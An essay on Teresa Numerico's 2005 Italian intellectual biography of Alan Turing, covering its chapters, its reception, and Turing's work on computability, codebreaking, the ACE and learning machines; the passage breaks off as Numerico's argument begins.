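# Teresa Numerico's "Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine" (2005)

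## The book, its author and its place in Italian writing on Turing

Teresa Numerico's *Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine* ("Alan Turing and the intelligence of machines", 2005) is an Italian intellectual biography of the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). Turing defined computation in 1936 using an imaginary machine, helped to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, designed one of the first electronic computers and proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence. Across this work, Numerico examines what Turing thought a machine was and what it could do with the right program. The Milan publisher FrancoAngeli published the book in its computing series. It has 208 pages, ending with a 21-page bibliography, according to its Library of Congress record.

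The logician Gabriele Lolli gives a chronology of Turing's life in Hosni's *Menti e macchine* (2015), a volume of essays from Pisa. Born in London on 23 June 1912, Turing went to Sherborne School and in 1931 to King's College, Cambridge, where he became a Fellow in 1935. His 1936 paper introduced the Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of instructions, and the universal machine, a Turing machine that can imitate any other when given its description. He spent 1936 to 1938 at Princeton. During the war he worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and from 1943 he was the chief Anglo-American consultant on decipherment. In 1945 he joined the National Physical Laboratory to design a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), and in 1948 he moved to Manchester University. He proposed his test for machine intelligence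 in 1950. The Royal Society elected him in 1951, when he was already working on a mathematical theory of biological growth. A court convicted him in 1952 for homosexuality, then a crime in Britain, and he died of cyanide poisoning on 7 June 1954.

When the book came out, Numerico held a doctorate in the history of science and technology and was a researcher at London South Bank University. She had taught computing for the humanities at Bologna and the theory of new media at Salerno. Her *Curriculum vitae* (2023) also lists a European scholarship in 1994 for a master's course in "Epistemology and Information Technology". She later moved to Roma Tre University in Rome. Most of her later books are about the web and data, including *Web Dragons* (2007, with Ian Witten and Marco Gori), on search engines, and *Big Data e algoritmi* (2021). But she also continued to write about Turing, for newspaper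 readers in *l'Unità* (2012) and for philosophers in *Language and communication in Turing's machine intelligence* (2016).

In its description of Numerico's book, FrancoAngeli says that people tend to identify Turing's work with the universal machine and the test, and calls this limiting, although both deeply influenced those who built computers and intelligent devices. Turing also considered machines that organise themselves, learn from their errors, change their own program in response to outside stimuli and choose some of their moves at random. Numerico therefore offers a connected account of his thinking about machines, in open discussion with his other interpreters. She presents him as perhaps the first prototype of the computer scientist, who wanted theoretical rigour as well as practical, reliable solutions that used few computing resources. FrancoAngeli also claims that his path anticipates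 all the main themes of the debate on artificial intelligence since the 1950s, but "all" is promotional wording that nothing in the chapter plan could support.

Numerico goes further in her own abstract, in the Roma Tre repository. Artificial intelligence and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener named in 1948, both claimed Turing as a master. According to the abstract, the last two chapters explain why both could do so, and Numerico maintains that Turing's position was hard to place in either group. This thesis is more contestable, because one can agree that Turing did much more than write two famous papers and still count him simply as a founder of artificial intelligence. Lolli's outline comes close to that by listing "artificial intelligence" among Turing's occupations for 1947–48, years before the field had its name.

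FrancoAngeli lists the book as unavailable, and no full text has turned up online. The publisher's description, Numerico's abstract and a table of contents with section titles are public. They show which subjects she covered, in what order and for what purpose, but rarely how she argued a point. Her later articles on the same questions are the closest guide to her arguments, though she may have changed her mind after 2005.

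### The six chapters

The opening chapter covers the theory of computability. It begins with David Hilbert's programme for the foundations of mathematics, then discusses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the decision problem (whether a mechanical procedure could determine if any given formula of logic is valid), the universal machine, and Turing's arguments for his definition of computability.

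Chapter two follows Turing to Princeton and covers his first contacts with John von Neumann, the mathematician who would later shape American computer design. It discusses Turing's work on ordinal logics, which are sequences of ever stronger formal systems, and on oracle machines, which can consult an outside source for answers that no Turing machine can compute. It also introduces "intuition" and "ingenuity", Turing's 1939 terms for spontaneous judgement in mathematics and for the arrangement of steps that supports it. The chapter closes with a hypothesis of the logician Emil Post and a letter to Max Newman, whose Cambridge lectures had introduced Turing to the decision problem.

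Numerico calls the war an "intermezzo" in the title of the third chapter, but in her abstract she gives it more weight and looks for the sources of Turing's thought in the codebreaking. The sections cover his interest in practical devices, his exchanges with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, his strategies against Naval Enigma, his visit to the United States, and his speech-enciphering project, Delilah. The last section covers the electronic codebreaking machine Colossus and Turing's contacts with the Testery, a Bletchley section that worked on German teleprinter messages.

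Chapter four presents two designs side by side for a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. They are EDVAC, which von Neumann described in a 1945 draft report, and Turing's ACE. Three of the chapter's seven sections are about von Neumann and the ENIAC, the American machine that came before EDVAC.

The fifth chapter is also about the ACE, which Numerico describes as the first project for an "intelligent" machine (the quotation marks are hers). It covers the organisation of the National Physical Laboratory and the project's difficulties there, then Turing's aims for the machine and his arguments that machines could be intelligent.

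Chapter six, on the simulation of intelligence, has the most sections. It begins with Turing's sabbatical year, then covers partly random machines and unorganised machines, which he imagined as assembled largely at random from standard parts and then trained. The next sections discuss his training experiments and "discipline" and "initiative", his words for obedience to instructions and for whatever else intelligence requires. The imitation game, the 1950 test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person using only written questions, comes after these. The chapter ends with the programming of the Manchester Mark I computer and then the Ratio Club, a British circle of researchers interested in cybernetics. The book closes with brief concluding remarks.

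The book's six chapters contain forty-six sections, counting introductions, and only one has the imitation game in its title. By that crude measure, the book matches its description. No section title mentions Turing's theory of biological growth, his conviction or his death. Numerico may deal with them in passing, since according to the book's description she does not neglect the complex sides of his character.

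The book also has no section on Turing's youth, where a history of his idea of the machine could well have started. Lolli's note in Hosni's volume starts there. In 1922 Turing read a children's book by E. T. Brewster that described the human body as an extremely complex machine. Some ten years later, still grieving for his school friend Christopher Morcom, he sent Morcom's mother a short essay on the nature of spirit, in which a will acts on the atoms of part of the brain and the body amplifies the effect. Lolli calls this position spiritualist and adds that Turing later changed his attitude on exactly this problem. Numerico opens her first chapter with Hilbert, and so presents Turing's machine from the start as an answer to a question in logic.

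### Italian writing on Turing before and after 2005

Italian readers first encountered Turing's work on machines mainly through translations. The philosopher of science Vittorio Somenzi and Roberto Cordeschi, a historian of artificial intelligence, included the 1950 paper in their anthology *La filosofia degli automi* ("The philosophy of automata"), which is dated 1986 in TecaLibri's *copertine scienze cognitive*, an online index of books. The 1994 edition also contains "Behavior, purpose and teleology", the 1943 article in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that machines that correct themselves by feedback can be described as having purposes. This is of some interest for Numerico's thesis, because Italian students could read Turing alongside the founders of cybernetics in a book whose subtitle refers to the origins of artificial intelligence.

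Lolli's edition *Intelligenza meccanica* (1994) made more of Turing's work available in Italian. It contains four writings and lectures from 1945 to 1950, according to AxGx's review of *Intelligenza meccanica* (2026). One of them is "Intelligent Machinery", the 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in which Turing described unorganised machines. Anyone who had read only the 1950 paper in Italian would have known little about the work discussed in most of Numerico's last chapter.

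Andrew Hodges's biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983) came out in Italian in 1991 and won a Comisso prize the year after. Guglielmo Tamburrini's *I matematici e le macchine intelligenti* (2002) analysed the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute whatever any algorithm can, and its implications for artificial intelligence and cognitive science.

By 2005 the main texts and a full biography were already available in Italian, so Numerico's contribution must lie in connecting them. She follows a single concept through the life that Hodges tells in full. The anthology and Lolli's edition present Turing's papers, and she connects these to the logic of the 1930s and the engineering of the ACE. She later remarked in *l'Unità* that secrecy about codebreaking had long kept Turing from getting full credit for his war work. Because she wrote two decades after Hodges, her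 third chapter probably drew on material he lacked in 1983, though the chapter plan alone does not prove it.

Two collections came out of study days held three days apart in October 2012 for the centenary of Turing's birth. Lolli and the logician Piergiorgio Odifreddi contributed essays with the same titles to both. The Pisa volume, *Menti e macchine* (2015), is for a general readership. In its foreword, Hosni hopes that the book will help make Turing's name as familiar in Italy as it had become in Britain, and explains that the lectures it is based on were for school and university students.

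Its most substantial chapter on this subject is by Cordeschi and Tamburrini, who reconstruct artificial intelligence as a research programme based on five theses: that intelligence depends on how a system is organised and can exist in materials other than living tissue; that researchers can test ideas about it by building artefacts; that the same method will extend to creativity and consciousness; that intelligent behaviour needs symbolic representations of the world; and that it is useful to explain some machines, like people, by their purposes. Cordeschi and Tamburrini hold that these theses circulated before Turing, in cybernetics and earlier, and that he recast them around the general-purpose digital computer. They set the imitation game aside because, in their view, research in the field went on almost without it.

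Cordeschi, Tamburrini and Numerico all think that the Turing test has too large a place in accounts of Turing, but they disagree about where he belongs. Cordeschi and Tamburrini's chapter presents him as a pioneer of artificial intelligence who transformed ideas inherited from cybernetics, while Numerico's abstract places him outside both the artificial intelligence and cybernetics groups. The difference may be partly one of labels, because Cordeschi and Tamburrini define the artificial intelligence programme broadly enough to include neural networks and Turing's unorganised machines. Under a narrower definition, limited to programs that manipulate symbols, Numerico's Turing would look much more like an outsider.

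The Bari volume, Petrocelli's *Alan Mathison Turing* (2014), came from Numerico's publisher and covers the man as well as the work, with essays on homosexuality and science, computer architecture and semiotics. The title of Chiara Porcelluzzi's essay, on cryptology and heuristics at the origin of mechanical intelligence, suggests a wartime source that Numerico had also stressed. In the opening essay, Augusto Garuccio describes the universal machine as capable of answering any problem that admits a logical answer, which is the kind of easy description Numerico wanted to escape. Turing proved nearly the opposite in his 1936 paper, that some well-posed questions have answers that no such machine can supply in every case.

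In *Abitare l'incomputabile*, Turrini (2025) returns to the logic, arguing that Turing reached a definition of the computable only through his search for the uncomputable, and that the 1936 paper never claimed that a procedure could capture all of human thought. He also insists that Turing's machines were hypothetical mechanical devices and more than idealised human clerks, which answers the question in Numerico's abstract. He does not cite her, but his bibliography contains no work in Italian.

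Other recent publications are for different readers. FrancoAngeli has published an Italian version of Sara Turing's memoir of her son, and Diego Marconi has edited a new edition of the 1950 paper, *Macchine calcolatrici e intelligenza*, and written its concluding essay.

### Reception, and a second publication of 2005

Web searches turn up no review of Numerico's book, though one may exist. Few works cite it. Cordeschi and Tamburrini name it beside Hodges's biography and Jack Copeland's edition *The Essential Turing* (2004) when they describe Turing's part in early programs and large computers, and his dealings with von Neumann, as by now well known. There they cite it for the history of the computer and do not discuss its thesis about the two movements. The reference list of *Turing: la vita, l'opera, l'impatto* (2012), an Italian survey from the centenary year, omits it.

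Citations of the book can be hard to trace for two reasons. Numerico gives its title in a slightly different form in a 2015 article, and she also published an English chapter on Turing in 2005, "From Turing Machine to 'Electronic Brain'", in a volume on the ACE edited by Copeland. When she cites "Numerico 2005" in a 2010 article, she means this chapter, not the Italian book. Oxford University Press reissued Copeland's volume for the centenary as *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain* (2012), where her chapter appears among the historical essays, before the engineers' first-hand accounts and Turing's 1945 proposal. The favourable reviews the publisher quotes are of Copeland's volume.

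## The universal machine and the first computers

### The decision problem and Turing's machines

In 1928, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the decision problem for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". They wanted a procedure that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. As Lolli explains in Hosni's volume, the difficulty was that nobody had defined "procedure". A mathematician who found a working method could present it without such a definition, but proving that no method exists requires first saying what counts as one.

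Turing arrived at his definition by analysing what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person uses a finite stock of symbols, sees only a few squares at a time and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". The next step depends only on that state and on the symbols in view. Turing divided the work into steps too simple to divide further and gave them to a machine with a tape. In the notation that Lolli uses, each instruction has five parts:

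(state, symbol read, symbol written, move, next state)

The machine replaces the symbol it reads, moves one square left or right and enters the next state. No two instructions may begin with the same state and symbol, so the machine never has a choice. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, reproduce an example of Turing's, which looks like this in five-part form:

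| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | 0 | right | b |
| b | blank | blank | right | c |
| c | blank | 1 | right | d |
| d | blank | blank | right | a |

Starting in state a on an empty tape, this machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, with a blank square after each digit.

A table like this is a finite string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape in code. The universal machine, U, has one fixed table. Its tape carries the coded table of some machine M, followed by M's data, x. U looks up the instruction that M would follow, carries it out on another part of the tape and repeats the process. U(M, x) therefore gives the same result as M(x) for every Turing machine M. To make U do a different job, one changes only what is on the tape.

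There might still have been a cleverer method that no such machine could carry out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Hodges distinguishes three arguments that Turing gave against this. Turing appealed to the states of mind of the person calculating, imagined that person working from written notes instead, and showed that his machines could do much of what mathematicians naturally regard as computation. Alonzo Church at Princeton had reached a different definition of computability slightly earlier, and Turing proved in an appendix that the two agree. Their agreement is strong evidence for Turing's definition, but it cannot be a strict proof because the definition is meant to capture an informal idea.

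### The halting proof and Turing's own

Textbooks usually prove the limits of these machines as follows. Suppose a machine H could determine, for any machine p and any input, whether p eventually halts. We could then build a machine q that contains H. Given the description of p, q uses H to determine whether p halts when given that same description. If p halts, q goes into an endless loop; if p does not halt, q stops. When q is given its own description, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible. Everything in q apart from H is easy to build, so H cannot exist. The argument is called "diagonal" because q behaves differently from each machine when given that machine's description, and these cases lie on the diagonal of a grid with machines down the side and their descriptions, in the same order, along the top.

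Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's 1936 paper, which many authors credit with this proof. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a real number. He called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many.

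His own diagonal argument is about these digits. Suppose a machine could pick out the circle-free machines from a list of all machines. Another machine could then work out the nth digit of the nth circle-free machine, for each n in turn, and print a different digit. This second machine would print digits for ever, so it would be circle-free itself, yet its output would differ from that of every circle-free machine. From this contradiction Turing derived that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. He then constructed, for each machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints that symbol. A general procedure for deciding whether a formula is provable would therefore also decide whether a machine prints the symbol, so no such procedure exists.

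In a footnote, Lolli misdescribes the older version, saying that circular machines repeat the same digits. Hamkins and Nenu give a counterexample of a machine that searches for pairs of primes two apart and prints one digit for each pair. If the pairs ran out, the machine would be circular in Turing's sense, but it would keep checking new numbers without repeating anything. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit for the halting result, because the printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

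### Codebreaking as a source of Turing's thought

The first wartime project in Numerico's third chapter is Naval Enigma, the version the U-boats used. Turing took it on in 1939, when others thought it too hard, because he could have the problem to himself. Late that year he completed the logical design of the Bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for Enigma wheel positions that could have produced a given message. Staff then tested the candidates by hand. In her 2012 article for l'Unità, Numerico reports an expert view that breaking Naval Enigma shortened the war by at least two years. Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*, cites the same figure from the official historian F. H. Hinsley, but for all of Bletchley Park's signals intelligence.

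Early in 1943, Turing worked on speech encryption at Bell Labs in New York. After returning to England, he built his own speech scrambler, Delilah, at Hanslope Park in Buckinghamshire. This work gave him practice in electronics that few logicians had.

Thomas Flowers, a Post Office engineer, designed and built Colossus in consultation with Max Newman, though people often assume it was Turing's machine. It began work early in 1944 against the Lorenz cipher, which the German high command used for teleprinter messages. In 1942 Turing had devised a pencil-and-paper attack on Lorenz that involved adding each letter of a stream to its neighbour, which revealed hidden patterns. The procedures that Colossus later ran depended on the same step. The first Colossus had about 1,600 electronic valves. It stored no program, so its operators had to change plugs and switches for each new task. But it proved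 that large numbers of valves could work together reliably. Flowers later said that once Turing had seen it running, he was only waiting for a chance to build his universal machine.

Numerico's abstract does not specify which of Turing's ideas came from codebreaking. One possibility, which neither the abstract nor the chapter plan mentions, is his method of scoring evidence. He explains it in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that went online seventy years after the war. Evidence that multiplies the odds on a theory by a factor f scores 10 × log₁₀ f units, which he called decibans. His example is the theory that a certain man died of heart failure:

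- The man died in bed, as two thirds of heart-failure victims do in the example and a quarter of other people. The factor is 8/3, which scores 4.3 decibans.
- His father died of heart failure, which scores 3.8.
- His bedroom was on the ground floor, which scores 10.

The total is 18.1 decibans, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 64. Odds of 16 to 1 against the theory would become 4 to 1 in favour. Adding the scores is valid only if the three facts are independent, both among people who died of heart failure and among those who did not.

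The method turns a judgement of plausibility into addition, which a clerk or a machine can do, and it yields a conclusion that is probable but not certain. It is quite different from the logic of 1936, and anyone who wanted machines to act sensibly on incomplete evidence could have learned from it. That does not show that Turing was thinking of decibans when he later wrote about intelligence. Donald Michie, a fellow codebreaker, provides more direct evidence. He remembered Turing often talking at Bletchley about machines that would learn from experience and search for solutions using rules of thumb, with chess as his example. Turing also circulated a typescript on the subject, now lost. Michie was speaking in 1995, half a century later, but his account makes Numerico's claim plausible.

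### EDVAC and the ACE

John Womersley, who had read the 1936 paper before the war, recruited Turing to the National Physical Laboratory in 1945 and showed him von Neumann's report on the EDVAC. Turing finished his own proposal for the ACE by the end of that year.

| | EDVAC report, spring 1945 | ACE proposal, end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Abstract account of the machine's logical structure | Fairly complete design in 48 typed pages |
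| Circuits | Basic logic diagrams, little electronics | Detailed logic diagrams and electronic circuits |
| Sample programs | An early instruction code, little on programming | Specimen programs in machine code |
| Cost estimate | None | £11,200 |

Harry Huskey, who drew up the first detailed hardware designs for the EDVAC, said that von Neumann's report was no help. But comparing the report with Turing's proposal is a little unfair to von Neumann. The American projects were still classified, as Haigh (2014) notes in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*, and von Neumann's letters of the time are full of engineering detail. Turing also had the advantage of writing after von Neumann. He recommended reading his proposal together with von Neumann's report, and his diagram of an adding circuit is essentially von Neumann's.

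In *Turing's Zeitgeist*, Carpenter and Doran (2014) list twenty-one formative ideas in the ACE proposal and find five of them in the EDVAC report, including the stored program. The other sixteen include a library of reusable subroutines, programs that assemble other programs, and a way of keeping track of subroutines that call further subroutines, using operations Turing named BURY and UNBURY.

The two machines also differed in how they calculated. The EDVAC was to have a central unit for arithmetic. An ACE program consisted of transfers from one store to another, and some destinations performed operations, such as adding two numbers sent there. Turing preferred elaborate programs to elaborate hardware and complained of an American habit of "solving one's difficulties by means of much equipment rather than thought". FrancoAngeli's description of the book likewise attributes to him a liking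 for economical solutions.

In the 1936 paper, Turing needed only a finite number of steps, and it made no difference how long each one took. In a physical computer, the time needed to read memory mattered. Both designs stored digits as pulses of sound travelling through tubes of mercury, about five feet long in Turing's version, and a number was available only when it reached the end of its tube. Turing therefore had each instruction specify the location of the next, so that a careful programmer could place it where it would emerge just when the machine needed it. This made programs fast but hard to write.

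Numerico does not explain in her chapter title or abstract why she calls the ACE a project for an "intelligent" machine, but Turing's statements suggest a reason. In the ACE proposal, he told readers to treat the machine as entirely without intelligence, and so expected it to play chess badly if it only followed a routine. He then added that there were signs it could display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes". In a letter about the ACE, he said he was more interested in modelling the action of the brain than in practical computing. In a 1947 London lecture, he called for a machine that could learn from experience, and said that letting it alter its own instructions, as a stored-program computer can, would provide the mechanism.

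Her title and its quotation marks are both defensible on this evidence. Carpenter and Doran find artificial intelligence in Turing's proposal and not in von Neumann's report. But chess was only one item in a list of uses that included numerical work and jigsaw puzzles, and the laboratory wanted a calculator for the whole country. Organisational problems then delayed construction. The Pilot Model ran its first program in May 1950. It was for a time the fastest computer in the world, although it had only a few per cent of the memory Turing had planned.

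### From the 1936 paper to real computers

In a short article in the newspaper l'Unità, Numerico wrote that von Neumann used the Turing machine in 1945 to write the design of the stored-program computer. This is a strong claim, and she gives no evidence for it. Copeland has defended a similar view for many years, most recently in Copeland and Fan's *Turing and Von Neumann* (2023), which traces ideas from mathematical logic into the design of the computer.

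Much of the case depends on what von Neumann said about Turing. Stanley Frankel, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in a letter that in about 1943 or 1944 von Neumann urged him to study the 1936 paper and emphasised that the fundamental conception was Turing's. In 1946 von Neumann wrote to Norbert Wiener of Turing's "great positive contribution" in showing that one definite mechanism can be universal. Copeland and Proudfoot report that he also gave the paper to the engineers who were building his computer at Princeton. The letter to Wiener is the most reliable evidence of the three because von Neumann wrote it himself at the time, but it came a year after the EDVAC report. Frankel's recollection concerns the years before that report, but his letter appeared in print only in 1972.

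Haigh, a historian of computing, compares the documents instead. The EDVAC report describes numbered memory locations and instructions that combine an operation with an address, neither of which appears in Turing's 1936 paper. Von Neumann let a running program change the addresses in its instructions, which was how it chose between alternatives, but he prohibited it from changing the operations. Turing's paper never described a machine that altered its own instructions. Haigh therefore argues that von Neumann could not have copied unrestricted self-modification from Turing, since neither text contains it. He adds that the success of projects in the late 1940s depended mainly on whether their engineers could make large, fast memories work, and concludes that without Turing's paper the EDVAC report would have been the same, except perhaps for its notation.

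His textual points are sound, but he is less convincing when he denies that Turing's machine had an internal memory it could write on, because the universal machine writes on the same tape that holds its instructions. His conclusion about what would have happened without Turing is also only an informed guess, though Copeland's own encyclopedia entry gives it some support. According to that entry, Presper Eckert, an engineer on the ENIAC, apparently thought of keeping instructions in fast memory before von Neumann joined the group.

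In *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers*, Corry examines what Turing did between 1936 and 1939. If Turing already regarded the universal machine as a plan for a real one, the two devices he worked on in those years should show it. In 1937 he designed an electric multiplier from relays, for use in ciphers. In 1939 he began a machine for studying the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It was to add up waves with pulley wheels, like the tide predictor at Liverpool, and he could think of no other use for it. Corry finds no trace of the universal machine in either device. He also finds no evidence that Turing and von Neumann discussed computing at Princeton. Von Neumann had given up logic by then, and he recommended Turing for his work in other branches of mathematics.

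This is strong evidence against the idea that Turing was planning a computer in 1936, but it does not settle what either man thought by 1945. The evidence about Turing includes a draft fragment of the ACE proposal, which Copeland and Corry interpret in opposite ways. In it Turing explained that the memory of the 1936 machine would not suit a practical one, because the time needed to reach an item on a tape grows with the amount stored. Corry takes this to show how far the earlier idea was from a physical calculator, and notes that Turing did not mention instructions stored as data. Copeland takes it to show that Turing was adapting the earlier idea. I find Copeland's reading more convincing, because the fragment makes little sense unless Turing was comparing the two machines. In 1947 Turing called computers such as the ACE "practical versions of the universal machine".

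The link is therefore stronger for the ACE than for the EDVAC. While drafting his design, Turing connected it with the universal machine. Von Neumann knew the 1936 paper, and it probably gave him confidence that one fixed machine could carry out any program, but he had to find the architecture elsewhere.

No public source shows that Numerico defended the stronger thesis in 2005. One of her section titles places the ACE "between universal machine and technical solutions", and another places machine intelligence between "universality and physicality". Her account of von Neumann begins with his "obscene" interest in computational techniques, as he called it in a 1943 letter, written when military calculations had drawn him to computing machines. In her 2010 article *The New Machine*, she stresses that Turing saw little point in trying to prove practical and theoretical machines equivalent. This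 evidence suggests that her view was more cautious than the one in the newspaper sentence.

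## Intuition, initiative and machines that learn

In her 2010 article *The New Machine*, Numerico argued that Turing defined one kind of machine in 1936 and had arrived at a quite different one by 1948. The article covers much of the same material as the second chapter of her book and the first part of the sixth: Turing's 1939 work on logic, his letters to Max Newman, and then machines that learn.

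### Ordinal logics and the oracle

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. One remedy is to add that statement as an axiom, but the enlarged system also leaves some true statement unproved. Repeating the step gives a sequence of systems L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on. One can then combine all of these into a single system, Lω, and continue from there. Ordinals are the numbers that count these stages, including stages that come after infinitely many others.

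Turing examined how far this process could go in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), which grew out of his Princeton thesis. An ordinal logic is a uniform method that yields a formal system for each expression standing for an ordinal. Turing showed that every statement in an important class of true statements about whole numbers can be proved at some stage. Yet he told Newman that this theorem was "completely useless for the purpose of actually producing proofs". Before trusting a proof, a mathematician must know that the expression naming its stage stands for an ordinal. Turing noted that this amounts to judging that a statement of number theory is true. The difficulty Gödel found therefore remains, but it now lies in recognising ordinals.

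Oracle machines, which can consult an outside source called an oracle, come from the same paper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges gives two reasons for caution about identifying the oracle with human intuition. The oracle can immediately determine whether any given Turing machine is circle-free, which no person could do. Turing also showed that his argument for the incompleteness of ordinary machines applies equally to machines with an oracle.

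### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing described mathematical reasoning, rather schematically, as a combination of two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning", which are often but not always right. His example is the judgement that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. A detailed proof confirms it, but the proof also has intuitive steps, which are harder to doubt. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and perhaps diagrams, to make the intuitive steps as safe as possible.

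A formal logic changes the roles of intuition and ingenuity. It sets out in advance rules that everyone finds intuitively valid, and ingenuity then selects the permitted steps that lead to the desired theorem. Before Gödel, some people hoped that a finite set of rules would make intuition unnecessary. Turing instead eliminated ingenuity. A machine can list every theorem of a system by working through all possible proofs, so finding a proof takes only what Turing called patience. Intuition is still needed, and Turing wanted a logic that showed exactly where a proof relies on it.

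In Numerico's version, intuition places a bet on a conclusion and ingenuity makes the bet believable. That suits Turing's definitions, but it obscures the fact that he thought a machine could in principle replace one of the two faculties. (The publisher's contents list for Numerico's second chapter has "intuizione e impegno", or "intuition and commitment". The second word is presumably a slip for *ingegno*, ingenuity.)

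### The letters to Max Newman

Turing wrote to Newman about these ideas around 1940, while he was working on Naval Enigma. Copeland first published the two most relevant letters in his 2004 edition, a year before Numerico's book.

In the letter of 21 April, Turing illustrates ingenuity with the problem of finding a formula Q, in Church's notation for functions, such that Q(x) always reduces to x(Q(x)). One could search through a list of all formulas. But if a bystander writes down a correct one and says "try that", a short calculation will show that it works, and nobody needs to ask how the bystander found it.

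Numerico emphasizes another remark in this letter, about making proofs by "hitting on one and then checking up to see that it is right". She takes it as a sign that Turing now cared more about how mathematicians discover proofs than about formal guarantees. The context supports this reading less than she suggests. Turing had distinguished two limits on logic: no procedure decides which formulas a system can prove, and no system covers every method of proof. He accepted the picture of hitting on proofs only "in so far as we can shut our eyes" to the second limit. He added that, in theory, a long mechanical search could always replace the lucky hit. He concluded from incompleteness that mathematics needs many methods of checking.

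The other letter is undated, though a note in its folder (Turing Archive, *AMT/D/2*) suggests early 1940. This letter is better evidence for Numerico. Turing tells Newman that his attitude is too "radically Hilbertian". If there were one fixed machine for checking proofs, mathematicians would have to accept that they could never solve some problems. Turing instead imagines many machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. By choosing a suitable one, a mathematician can bring what is provable as close as desired to what is true, and this choice requires intuition.

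In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland finds a precise division of labour here, in which intuition selects the machine and the rest is mechanical. Numerico goes further and interprets the various machines as possible programs of an intelligent machine, which might choose among them itself if it could learn from experience. This is how she connects the logic of 1939 to the report of 1948, but Turing doesn't suggest this in his letter. He is writing about proof checkers, and he leaves the choice to the mathematician. Michie's memories of wartime talk about learning machines suggest that Turing was interested in both logic and learning machines in the same years, but they don't show that one interest led to the other.

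### The machines of the 1948 report

Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery" in the summer of 1948, after a year's leave in Cambridge. Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, criticised it severely, and the paper remained unpublished until 1968. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, explain the three types of unorganised machine in Turing's paper, which he called A-type, B-type and P-type.

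An A-type machine consists of N identical units, each in state 0 or 1. Each unit has two inputs, which the builder connects to the outputs of units picked at random. A central clock keeps them all in step. If unit r takes its inputs from units i and j, then

state of r at moment m = 1 − (state of i at m − 1) × (state of j at m − 1)

A unit therefore gives 0 only when both of its inputs were 1.

For example, a machine might have three units, each with the other two as its inputs, that start at 1,0,0. The first unit receives two 0s and gives 1. The other two each receive a 1 and a 0 and also give 1, so the machine moves to 1,1,1. Every unit now receives two 1s, so the next state is 0,0,0. Every unit then receives two 0s, so the machine returns to 1,1,1 and keeps alternating between these two states forever.

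A single outside intervention can end this alternation. If someone forces the third unit to 0 when the machine is at 1,1,1, the state becomes 1,1,0. The first two units then each receive a 1 and a 0 and stay at 1, while the third receives two 1s and stays at 0, so the machine stops alternating permanently. Turing called such outside action "interference", and training is a purposeful form of it.

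Turing designed the B-type to make training easier. Each connection has a device with a stored setting that the trainer can change. In one setting, the device turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In the other, it always sends 1, which in effect cuts the connection because the receiving unit then responds only to its other input. The trainer can organise a random network for a task by changing these settings. Turing claimed that a large enough B-type could do any required job, and could even become a universal machine with limited storage. Copeland and Proudfoot show that this is false for the machine as he defined it, which cannot, for example, compute "exactly one of these two inputs is 1". They fix this by putting two devices on each connection, so that two reversals can cancel out.

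The P-type is not a network at all. It is a Turing machine without a tape, and most of its table is blank. It has two special inputs, one for "pleasure" and one for "pain". Copeland and Proudfoot simplify Turing's example to five states:

| State | Entry in the table | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | A | not yet settled |
| 2 | 0, permanent | B | 4 |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B | 2 |
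| 4 | blank | A | not yet settled |
| 5 | 1, permanent | B | 1 |

To find the next state, one doubles the number of the present state, adds the entry and takes the remainder after dividing by 5. Suppose the machine starts in state 2, performs B and goes to state 4, where it performs A and finds a blank. It fills the blank with a random digit, marked as tentative. If the digit is 0, the machine goes to state 3, performs B and returns to state 2, so it repeats the sequence B, A, B. If the digit is 1, it stays in state 4 and keeps performing A.

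A trainer who wants B, A, B can give pleasure in the first case, which makes all tentative entries permanent. In the second case the trainer can give pain, which turns them all back into blanks, even the entry for state 3, which had nothing to do with the fault. These signals are crude, and Turing found the work hard. He managed, on paper, to train a P-type into a universal machine after giving it an external memory, but he called the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not enough like teaching a child.

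This kind of training instils discipline, which the universal machine has to perfection. Turing defined initiative only as whatever else intelligence requires, and he set out to find this "residue" in people and copy it in machines. He thought two approaches were worth trying. One starts with an unorganised machine and gives it discipline and initiative together, and the other adds initiative to an ordinary computer, which is already fully disciplined. Numerico's article discusses only the first.

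### Numerico's argument

Numerico concludes that Turing did not believe in the computational model of intelligence, "as many interpreters erroneously affirm". Her reasoning has four steps:

1. From 1939, Turing doubted that formal rules were enough even for mathematics, and he gave the mathematician's own choices a place in logic.
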